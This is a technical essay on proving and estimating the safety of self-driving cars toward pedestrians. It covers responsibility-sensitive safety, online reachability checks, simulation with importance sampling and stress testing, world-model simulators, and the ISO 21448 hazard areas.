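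In heavy traffic, the car calculates a limit for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest one. Twelve neighbours require 12 calculations, rather than one for every combination of their possible actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their rules to make this possible. For example, they did not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the first car might need to brake for one in front at the same moment.

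They also proved that there would be no collisions if all road users kept to the rules and the assumed limits, even where buildings and vehicles block the view, a result they called "utopia". A single compliant car on a real road gets a weaker guarantee, which is that if it crashes, somebody broke a rule or exceeded a limit. That person may not be involved in the collision. For example, a driver might swerve at the last moment around a stationary car, which the self-driving car behind then hits despite having kept a safe gap. The self-driving car was entitled to assume that the driver ahead had also kept a safe gap, so the driver who broke the rule is the one who swerved and avoided the crash.

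### A pedestrian behind a van

The same method applies to pedestrians, with different numbers. In one example, if a pedestrian standing on a residential street takes half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², she could cover 50 cm before stopping. The car must therefore always be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around her. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, but on some roads with a pavement the car has priority and may assume that people on the pavement will stay there.

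Suppose that a pedestrian may step out from behind a van 12 metres ahead. A car that holds its speed *v* for half a second and then brakes at a rate *b* can stop in time if 0.5*v* + *v*²/(2*b*) is no more than 12. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it can be travelling at up to 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. At 4 m/s², the limit is 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. A speed limit of 30 km/h would be low enough if the car brakes at 6 m/s², but slightly too high if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the car might still be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the half second after the pedestrian appears, the two limits drop to about 8 and 6.6 m/s.

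The 12 metres are also an assumption. As the car gets closer to the van, someone could step out 6 metres ahead, then 3. To stop within 3 metres, even a car that brakes at 6 m/s² would have to pass the van, and every other parked vehicle on the street, at no more than 13 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this crawl by letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into the road. Their formulas cap the speed the car must assume for a hidden person, and the cap can depend on the place and on who has priority. However well the car follows the formulas, the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out faster than the cap, which is one of the most important cases in the claim about people crossing.

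### Checking each path while driving

A car can use reachability analysis instead of fixed distance formulas. Given a starting position and a model of how an object moves, software works out whether the object could ever reach a particular state. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) explains that the car is safe if no collision state can be reached. Engineers can do this analysis in advance for a fixed system, but a car can also do it while driving, for the street it is on. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

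Suppose a pedestrian is at the kerb and engineers assume that she moves at no more than 2 m/s. She will be within 2 metres of her current position after one second and within 6 metres after three. The software computes a growing region like this for every road user and removes the places that the person or vehicle may not legally enter. The car may then use only paths that stay out of these regions. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a Technical University of Munich release about work by Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and others, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it uses simplified models in which people and cars can move more freely than real ones, so real movements stay inside the computed region, as the guarantee requires.

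But the regions soon cover most of the road. A car that had to keep its whole plan clear of them would hardly move. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solved this by checking only the first part of each plan and requiring an emergency manoeuvre for what follows. The check works like this:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will probably do.
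2. The software finds the latest point on the path from which the car could still escape, whatever the others lawfully do.
3. From that point, it computes a fail-safe manoeuvre, by braking or by swerving into another lane, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.
4. If it finds one, the car may drive the path as far as that point. If not, the car keeps to the last path that passed, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at its end.

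This is another induction. The car starts at a standstill, and at every step it either has a new verified manoeuvre or still has the old one. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff present the method as a way to avoid having testers verify an impractical number of scenarios. The car checks the situation it is in, so nobody has to foresee that situation.

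The method also works with any planner, because the software examines the proposed path and not how the planner arrived at it. This makes it attractive for end-to-end driving models, as long as another part of the system supplies the positions of nearby people and cars.

### Trials on a track and in Munich traffic

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. With a foam car in its lane, the BMW sped up to about 10 m/s, and the fail-safe manoeuvre then stopped it just in front of the foam car.

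In another experiment, the car's sensors detected a foam pedestrian at the edge of the lane, and a computer simulated the pedestrian jaywalking at 1.5 m/s. Pek and Althoff timed the pedestrian's entry to force the car to swerve. The car moved into the next lane at about 12 m/s, passed the pedestrian and stopped. It avoided a collision in every experiment, but the track was simple, and the researchers chose how the pedestrian would move.

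They also wanted to know whether the check would keep interrupting normal driving. A human drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between Munich and a suburb in afternoon traffic, and afterwards they ran the software on the recordings. On the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and found a fail-safe manoeuvre in 6,056 of them, or 98.36%. The percentages that they report for the other 101 correspond to these counts:

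| Reason for the intervention | Checks | Justified? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | No |
| Software failed to compute a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle driving off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

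The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This is good evidence that a car with such a check can still drive normally, but much weaker evidence about injuries, because the software never controlled the car in traffic and the three checks involving a pedestrian came from a single encounter.

### Planning for people the car cannot see

In February 2024, a Waymo car hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck at a San Francisco intersection. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites this crash and two similar ones, all with only minor injuries, as a reason to extend the guarantee to hidden road users. The paper's software assumes that someone obeying the rules could be in any place the car can't see, and updates the possibilities as the car sees more of the road.

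They tested it in a simulation of a single lane. A car travelling at just over 50 km/h approaches a crest, which cuts its view from 50 metres to 15, and there may be a stationary car on the other side. They compared three planners. The first didn't account for the hidden road and was going too fast to stop in time. The second had a safety check but didn't take it into account when planning, so it braked hard before the crest even when the road beyond was empty. Their own planner slowed down early and could stop in time. With their figures of 5 m/s² for braking and 0.2 seconds of delay, a car can stop within 15 metres from a speed of about 41 km/h.

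A human who slows down beside a parked van does much the same thing. The simulation contained no pedestrians, though, and it assumed that the car detects everything in its line of sight.

The braking figure is again a choice. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used 4 m/s² for emergency braking as a compromise. Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it makes the car hesitant because the car has to allow for more of what others might do.

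### Learned planners and neural networks

In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) put a reachability check around a language model. They gave GPT-4o a written description of the traffic and asked it to rank three actions, and their software took the first one that passed the check. In one example, they told the model to drive faster. Its first two suggestions were ways of moving into the right-hand lane, and both would have led to a collision. Its third suggestion, to slow down and stay in lane, passed.

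In 800 recorded urban scenarios, at least one of the three suggestions passed the software's check 99.8% of the time on average, and the software used an emergency manoeuvre the rest of the time. For this experiment, however, it checked each action only against what the other road users did in the recording, not against everything they could lawfully have done. The result shows that the model usually suggests something workable, but it hardly tests the guarantee.

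In all this work, the researchers prove properties only of the path, not of the network that proposed it. Proving properties of the network is much harder. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a signal or output zero. Even 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these two states, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but the amount of computation still grows quickly with the size of the network, and driving models have far more than 300 units.

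Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would have to write down what to prove. "Brake if a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead" is a precise condition when the input is a list of objects and positions, but for camera images the engineer needs a mathematical definition of every image that shows a pedestrian 12 metres ahead. Anyone who had that definition would already have a perfect pedestrian detector. This is the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described, and here it affects the proof itself.

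Researchers have therefore concentrated on smaller systems with clearer inputs:

- Hawasly and colleagues describe decision trees, learned from recorded traffic, that estimate where other vehicles are heading. A solver can prove properties of these trees, and in four urban scenarios they were about as accurate as deep learning. For planning, the same company trained a neural network to imitate a slower planner and added a step that corrects its output. If the correction doesn't finish in time, the car may violate its specification.
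- *From Global to Local* (2026) covers a network that learns which states are safe. Its certificates are probabilistic, so they leave some chance of error, and a conventional controller takes over outside the certified region. The example is one racing drone overtaking another.
- FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* concerns planners trained by reinforcement learning. It attributes the lack of rigorous guarantees to the complexity of the models and the randomness of their training, and turns to checks made while driving.

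None of this amounts to a proof about a complete end-to-end driving model.

According to *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), computing the regions in complex traffic is still too slow for a moving car. Pek and Althoff needed less than 40 milliseconds, but they used simplified models that were less precise. The 2025 paper proposes a neural network to speed up the calculation. The engineer then has to show that the network never computes a region that is too small, since a pedestrian could be in the part it left out.

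### If the car does not see the pedestrian

All these proofs concern planning, and they assume that the car perceives the street correctly. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If the perception system misses a woman in a dark coat, the software computes no region for her, and a path through her position can pass the check.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that perception is the easier part to test. Camera footage depends only slightly on how the car drives, so engineers can test new perception software on old recordings. They also want at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system makes a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They therefore argue that around 100,000 hours of recordings would be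 enough.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. Fog can impair cameras and lidar at the same time, and two networks trained on similar data may both fail to recognise two people carrying a sofa. If one in a hundred of the first system's mistakes coincides with a mistake by the second, they fail together once in about 3 million hours, about 300 times as often as intended.

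Nyberg and colleagues suggest the more modest remedy of treating a strip at the edge of the visible area as if it were hidden. This would help with a pedestrian at the limit of the sensors' range, but not with one in plain view whom the car fails to recognise.

### If other people exceed the limits

Pek and Althoff criticise responsibility-sensitive safety for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness. In their experiments, they assumed that pedestrians walk at no more than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². A child chasing a ball can easily exceed both limits. Their prediction software can adapt when it detects someone breaking a rule, but by then the child may already be in the road.

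Drivers also break traffic rules. Lin and colleagues left formal traffic rules out of their test on recorded traffic because many of the recorded drivers had broken them.

Defenders answer part of this objection well by pointing out that some assumptions are unavoidable. Human drivers make them too, or they could never pass an oncoming car. Writing the assumptions down lets other people challenge them. A regulator can reject an assumed limit of 2 m/s as too low for a street with a school, and after a crash an investigator can determine which limit someone exceeded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the car to compensate for other people's mistakes when it can do so without causing another crash.

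The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. For a set of common driving situations, it identifies the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard a car in front may brake. It does not set the values, so a company can follow the standard with a gap of either 15 metres or 25.

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, found no universal agreement on which assumptions to use, and pointed out that ships and aircraft do have agreed rules for avoiding collisions. They translated several definitions of safety into the same mathematics. The strictest assumes that the other driver is trying to hit the car. Responsibility-sensitive safety assumes that both cars brake at fixed rates, and the simplest definition assumes that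 both keep their current speed and direction. Two cars in the same positions at the same speeds can therefore be safe under one definition and unsafe under another.

More cautious assumptions about how other people behave make the guarantee stronger but the car slower. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the safe-distance formulas of responsibility-sensitive safety as intentionally conservative, which it considers right for cars on the road but unhelpful for generating difficult tests. Engineers have to measure or simulate how often real people exceed a given limit.

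### Causing a crash and being in one

In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light as a car approaches on green. The car may keep to its normal speed, and if she steps out when it is too close to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her. Pek and Althoff similarly see an advantage in being able to show, after a collision, that somebody else broke a traffic rule. That matters to a manufacturer in court, but it doesn't make the pedestrian's injuries less serious.

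A proof that the car never causes a crash, as the formulas define cause, does not establish the claim about people crossing, because that claim covers every injury that the reference driver would have avoided. Suppose a car passes a parked van at the speed limit and hits a child who runs out. Under the formulas, the car may not be to blame, but the injury counts against the car if the reference driver would have avoided it by slowing down beside the van. Blame is therefore too narrow a measure of safety, though it is useful in designing a planner, because an engineer needs a target that the car can meet by its own actions.

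With the numbers for the standing pedestrian, a car could pass her at 40 km/h with little more than half a metre to spare and still satisfy the formulas of responsibility-sensitive safety. Hawasly and colleagues call the requirements weak, and want to include more of what the Highway Code asks of drivers, such as not pulling out in a way that makes someone else slow down. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats the formulas only as one possible source of safety thresholds for individual manoeuvres, within a wider description of competent driving.

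## Estimating risk in simulation without a list

The proofs hold as long as pedestrians keep within the assumed limits and the car detects them. To estimate how much harm remains when either condition fails, engineers can run the driving system in a simulated city and count the collisions.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) puts this in mathematical form. Engineers stop requiring the car to be safe in every possible situation. They describe how likely each situation is with a probability distribution *P*, and ask how likely a situation drawn from it is to end badly:

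*p* = *P*(*f*(*X*) ≤ *γ*)

*X* is a random situation, *f*(*X*) is a safety score for the resulting drive, and *γ* is the threshold for failure. The paper's main example of a score is the shortest time to collision during the drive. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user if both kept moving as they were.

For the claim about people crossing, each simulation run might be one encounter with one person. If the car meets someone crossing every 10 km, the limit of one injury per 10 million km equals one injury per million encounters, so the simulation has to measure a probability of around one in a million. After each collision, the tester also has to rerun the encounter with the reference driver, because the claim counts only collisions that this driver would have avoided.

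With a distribution, nobody has to write an entry for a child in a dark coat on a wet evening. The model only has to generate children, dark coats and wet evenings as often as they occur in the city, both separately and together. It can still omit things, however. If nobody included people carrying a sofa, the model gives them a probability of zero.

### Building the traffic

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording of what other road users did on a real street, with the driving system in place of the car that recorded them. The other road users can't react to the driving system, so if it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it. Recordings are also limited to the movements and traffic that somebody encountered, as *HelloWorld* (2026) points out.

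Rule-based traffic does react, because each simulated driver follows a formula that, for example, sets acceleration according to the speed and distance of the car in front. But the common formulas, which researchers developed to reproduce traffic flow, simulate dangerous encounters poorly, according to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026).

A third option is to train neural networks on recorded traffic and let them control the other road users. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge benchmark scores how closely such agents match the spread of behaviour in recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the benchmark's nine measures, which include speed, following distance and staying on the road. An agent can score well by being realistic in ordinary traffic, so the score is weak evidence of how well it reproduces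 rare mistakes that the recordings hardly contain.

Researchers at the University of Michigan therefore add the mistakes separately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe three steps:

1. They use recordings to estimate how likely a driver is to take each possible action in a given situation. The probability of a whole simulated drive is then the probability of its starting positions multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions that follow.
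2. They give each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Such lapses can lead to dangerous lane changes, run red lights and collisions at roundabouts.
3. They compare the simulated crashes with crash statistics and adjust the frequency of each kind of error, by a factor of two at most in each round, until the types of crash match.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team reports that the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to crash statistics. Different mixtures of errors can also produce the same human crash rate. An automated car may cope well with drivers who brake late but badly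 with drivers who run red lights, so its crash rate depends on the mixture.

The tester also has to choose what input the driving system receives. A list of objects and their positions takes little computation to produce, but it tests only the planning. A woman in a dark coat is on the list even if the cameras would have missed her. Testing perception as well requires simulated camera images and lidar measurements. An end-to-end driving model usually needs such data for any test.

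### Why plain sampling is too slow

Suppose the tester draws *n* encounters from the distribution and the car fails in *k* of them. The estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*. Its standard deviation, which measures how much it would vary from one test to another, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error:

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The approximation holds when *p* is small. Since *np* is the number of failures the tester can expect to see, the precision depends on failures and hardly at all on successful runs. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If one encounter in a million fails, the tester needs

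*n* = 100/0.000001 = 100,000,000 runs.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same result in the form of a rule of thumb: estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. A car that is ten times safer therefore needs a test ten times as long.

In one of the Michigan tests, 3,500 laps of a virtual town took 936 hours on several cloud computers. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

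### Making danger common and correcting for it

Rare-event simulation makes dangerous encounters more frequent and then corrects the estimate. The usual technique is importance sampling. The tester draws encounters from a second distribution *q*, in which danger is common, and gives each encounter a weight, which is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. The estimate is

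*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if encounter *xᵢ* ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose that in one encounter out of 100,000 somebody steps out from behind a van without looking, and that the car hits one in ten of these people and nobody else. The probability of failure is then one in a million. The tester now makes people step out in one encounter out of ten. The car still hits one in ten of them, so 1% of the runs fail. Stepping out is 10,000 times as common in the test as on the street, so each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000. After 10,000 runs the tester has seen about 100 failures, and the estimate is

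(100 × 1/10,000)/10,000 = 0.000001.

A hundred failures with equal weights give a relative error of 10%, so 10,000 runs have done the work of 100 million.

But the tester had to know where the danger was. Suppose the car has another fault, which nobody suspects, that makes it hit one in a million of the people who cross in plain view. The true probability of failure is now about two in a million. Around 9,000 of the 10,000 runs are ordinary crossings, and the chance that the fault shows up in at least one of them is less than 1%. The tester will almost certainly report about half the true figure, one in a million, give or take 10%. If the fault does show up, that failure has a weight of about 1.1 and makes the estimate more than a hundred times larger. The method gives the right answer when averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, but a tester usually does the test only once.

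The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) shows that a single run would then give the exact probability of failure. But to construct this *q*, the tester would already have to know every failure and the probability being estimated, so practical methods approximate the ideal *q*.

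### From one lane change to whole drives

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used importance sampling for one manoeuvre, in which another vehicle changes lanes in front of the car. The method is harder to apply to whole drives, because many vehicles make decisions several times a second. Each decision whose probability is changed multiplies the weight by another factor, and the product can vary so much that the estimate becomes useless.

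In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by having the simulated vehicles drive normally almost all the time. At a dangerous moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, while the others still drive normally. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning and rewarded it for making the crash estimate less variable. Ordinary training failed because most moments of a drive carry no information about crashes. They therefore removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which in one setting meant skipping 99.78% of the time steps.

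They compared how many runs each method needed before the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate:

| Test | Plain sampling | Accelerated | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
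| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware responded to virtual vehicles. The track figures for plain sampling, including the 25 million laps, are calculated requirements, not laps actually driven.

On the 400-metre highway, the hostile traffic raised the share of runs with a crash from about 0.000016% to 0.32%. If all those crashes had carried the same weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough for the stated precision. Because the weights were unequal, the test needed 91,000 runs on average, still far fewer than ordinary traffic would have required. I would trust the results from 156 and 117 runs less, since such short tests could easily miss an unsuspected fault like the one in the example.

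The speed-up covers only test runs, not the simulation used to train the network. The surrounding traffic consisted only of vehicles, in no particular weather, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about people crossing. Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result of plain sampling in the same simulated traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

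### What the Michigan group did next

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source simulator that uses this approach and includes pedestrians and cyclists. It defines each kind of trouble by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a pedestrian near a gap in the traffic may suddenly cross, and the tester can adjust the probability of this to match crash records.

Liu and colleagues then used TeraSim to test a recent version of Autoware. After about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, the university's test town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The test also exposed a bug that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout in a particular position, the car replanned its path and got stuck. The developers fixed the bug after the team reported it.

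This is good evidence that Autoware wasn't ready for public roads, but it is a weaker test of the method. The crash rate of a system that crashes about every 330 miles is easy to measure, since plain simulation would estimate it with a 10% error after about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as the average Michigan driver, the same precision would take 33 million miles, and the tester would depend far more on having made the right dangers common in the simulation.

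The crash types in that estimate all involve other vehicles. In a separate set of staged cases with pedestrians, Autoware hit the person in 26 of 33 crossings away from a crosswalk and in none of 50 at a crosswalk. The researchers chose these cases to cover several levels of risk, with more at the dangerous end, so 26 out of 33 is not an estimate of how often the software would hit someone in a city. They also gave the software the true position of every object, so the failures came from its decisions, not its cameras.

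### Looking for failures without counting them

Engineers often want examples of failure more than a failure rate, because they can fix a fault once they have seen it. But useful examples are hard to find. If a simulated pedestrian can do anything, he can always throw himself in front of the car, and engineers learn nothing from that collision.

Adaptive stress testing deals with this by searching for the most likely failure. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), it looks for the disturbances *a* that

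maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *sₜ*, *aₜ*) subject to *sₜ* ∈ *E*

where the *s* are the successive states of the simulation and *E* is the set of states that count as failure. The search is usually a reinforcement learning program. It loses points when a run ends without a collision, and loses more the less likely its disturbances were. Researchers first used the method on a collision avoidance system for aircraft, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which applied it to cars.

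The search can still produce useless results. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported that it tended to find crashes no driver could have avoided, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge about driving into the reward.

Most of this work used simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In their simulation a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. They compared three ways of choosing the errors:

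| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model trained to produce failures | 300 | 3.1% |

The stress test found more failures, but they followed a similar pattern and needed much less likely errors. The diffusion model, the kind of generative network behind many image generators, found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and plausible. In four of the nine, the truck could no longer have braked in time, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

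Warner and colleagues set the position errors at the largest size that a safety specification might allow rather than measuring them on a real sensor, so none of the three percentages is a failure rate for the truck. The 2,000 clean runs also don't show that failures are very rare, because a truck that failed on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 13% chance of completing all 2,000 without a failure.

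A single failure refutes a claim that the car never hits anyone. But *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that neither a single failure nor a search that finds none settles whether a failure rate is within a required limit. The claim about people crossing allows one injury per million encounters, so to refute it the tester has to show that the failures already found add up to a higher rate. If a search finds a collision that happens whenever a cyclist passes a bus in the rain, and this situation occurs in one encounter out of 50,000, the claim is false. A search that finds no failures may have covered the wrong situations or stopped too early.

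Language models can widen the search. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one model wrote scenarios from a description of the system and its surroundings, and another criticised them and sent them back for revision. A simulator then ran the scenarios. If the system did badly, the program prompted for similar scenarios, and otherwise for something new. Everything ran on a laptop, and the system under test was a simulated robot navigating around obstacles in a circular arena, so the study is more a demonstration of the method than evidence about cars. The smaller models also tended to repeat a few themes.

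Language models are attractive for testing driving because their training text describes far more situations than any fleet has recorded. A model might well suggest a scenario in which two people carry a sofa across the road. But it doesn't give a reliable figure for how often this happens, and someone has to find that out before the scenario can contribute to an estimate of risk.

### Learned world models as simulators

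A conventional simulator consists of parts that engineers designed, such as a model of how lidar beams reflect off a wet road. A world model is a network that has learned from recordings to produce what the sensors would show next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes it as

*p*(*oₜ*₊₁ | *o*≤*ₜ*, *a*≤*ₜ*, *c*)

which is the probability of the next observation, given all earlier observations, the car's actions so far, and optional instructions *c* such as "heavy rain".

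Waymo (2026) introduced a model of this kind in February, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or describe a scene in words. Published examples include an elephant in the road and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the model can produce scenes that Waymo's cars never recorded. An older method reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, but its images degrade badly when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

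Testers need more than the ability to simulate almost any scene to estimate risk. The elephant is in the simulation because somebody asked for it, so its presence does not show how often elephants appear on real roads. The announcement also gives no measurements of how closely the results of simulated drives match those of real ones.

That agreement is hard to establish. World models learn mostly from recordings of competent driving, which contain hardly any cases where the driver failed to brake for a pedestrian. If the system under test fails to brake, the model has to generate an outcome that its training data hardly covers, and it might show the pedestrian jumping clear or fading from the picture. The tester would then record a safe drive. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the action-coverage gap. A related problem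 is that the model trains on real histories but has to continue from its own output during a simulation. *HelloWorld* reduces this mismatch by exposing the model to its own output during training, but acknowledges that some of it remains.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should pass in order before anyone uses its results as safety evidence:

- **L0:** the generated video looks plausible and stays stable.
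- **L1:** different actions by the car lead to different outcomes.
- **L2:** the developer states the conditions and the length of simulation for which the outcomes hold, and the simulator rejects anything outside them.
- **L3:** when something goes wrong, the tester can tell whether the simulator or the driving system was at fault.
- **L4:** within the stated conditions, good results in simulation go with good results on the road.

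When two driving world models, Vista and Epona, were measured against the lower levels, the one with the better-looking video followed the car's commanded actions less faithfully. Two models are too few for a general rule, but they show that convincing video doesn't guarantee a correct outcome.

### Testing the simulator

If a simulator's streets are easier to drive than real ones, tests miss failures and give engineers false confidence. A simulator can also introduce faults of its own, so engineers waste time on failures that would never happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 94% reported some way of measuring the gap or checking a remedy, but only 61 studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as how similar the images are and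 how similarly the car behaves. A study may show that its simulated images resemble photographs without showing that the car passes and fails the same tests with both.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to drive a route on a track, recreate it in the simulator with the same software, and compare the steering, the braking and the distance to a dummy pedestrian. Engineers also have to check each condition that the test depends on. For rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that besides setting a rain machine or simulator to the right number of millimetres per hour, testers should compare the drops and their effect on perception with those of natural rain. The UN drafts also call for manufacturers to justify the simulations they rely on.

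*Sim2Val* (2025) also uses paired runs to make measurements from the road more precise. Suppose a company has real drives through some junctions, simulated versions of the same drives, and many more simulated drives. If the paired drives come out worse in the simulator than the larger set does, the real sample probably contains unusually difficult junctions, and the analyst can correct the real average accordingly. In one case, 138 real drives combined with simulation measured the closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives would have alone. This worked because the simulated and real distances were very closely correlated. Every drive has a closest distance, but real collisions are too rare for analysts to check whether the simulator predicts them equally well.

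### When the traffic model is wrong

The rarest behaviour is the hardest to check and has the greatest effect on the risk estimate. Many traffic models use a normal distribution, or bell curve, to describe how far drivers depart from their expected acceleration. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this distribution with recordings from the United States, Europe and China. Departures of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve predicts. The error is easy to overlook because the curve fitted ordinary driving well enough. A distribution whose tails shrink more slowly matched the recordings much better, and simulations using it produced crash rates in line with real statistics without later correction. The study covers only vehicles, and pedestrians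 may have their own kinds of extreme behaviour.

An error like this does not show up in the margin of error. In the van example, the traffic model had somebody step out without looking in one encounter in 100,000. If the rate on real streets is one in 10,000, the tester should have given each failure a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 1/10,000. The tester reports one injury per million encounters, give or take 10%, but the true figure is one per 100,000. Running the test for longer only narrows the margin around the wrong number, because the margin reflects only chance variation in the sample.

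The tester can at least find out how much such an error would change the estimate. They can reuse the same 10,000 runs for any assumed frequency of stepping out, because only the weights change. If observers on the city's streets can narrow the frequency to between one in 200,000 and one in 20,000, the estimate lies between 0.5 and 5 injuries per million encounters. The limit of one per million falls inside that range, so the tester can't yet tell whether the car meets the claim, and needs to observe more pedestrians rather than run more simulations.

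## Estimating what has not been seen

Watching more pedestrians shows how often people step out from behind vans, but not how often events occur that nobody has thought to count. A reviewer of the claim about people crossing therefore needs to estimate how often the car will meet situations missing from every recording and simulation, and how often it will injure someone when it does.

### Known and unknown hazards

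ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, deals with this problem in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers harm that a car causes although nothing in it is broken, for example because its cameras can't pick out a dark coat at dusk. The coat and the dusk together form a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

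| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in plain view and the car yields | Area 2: a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses at dusk and the cameras often miss her |
| Unknown | Area 4: a man crosses in a dinosaur costume, and the car would yield to him as to anyone else | Area 3: two people carry a sofa across, and the car would not recognise them |

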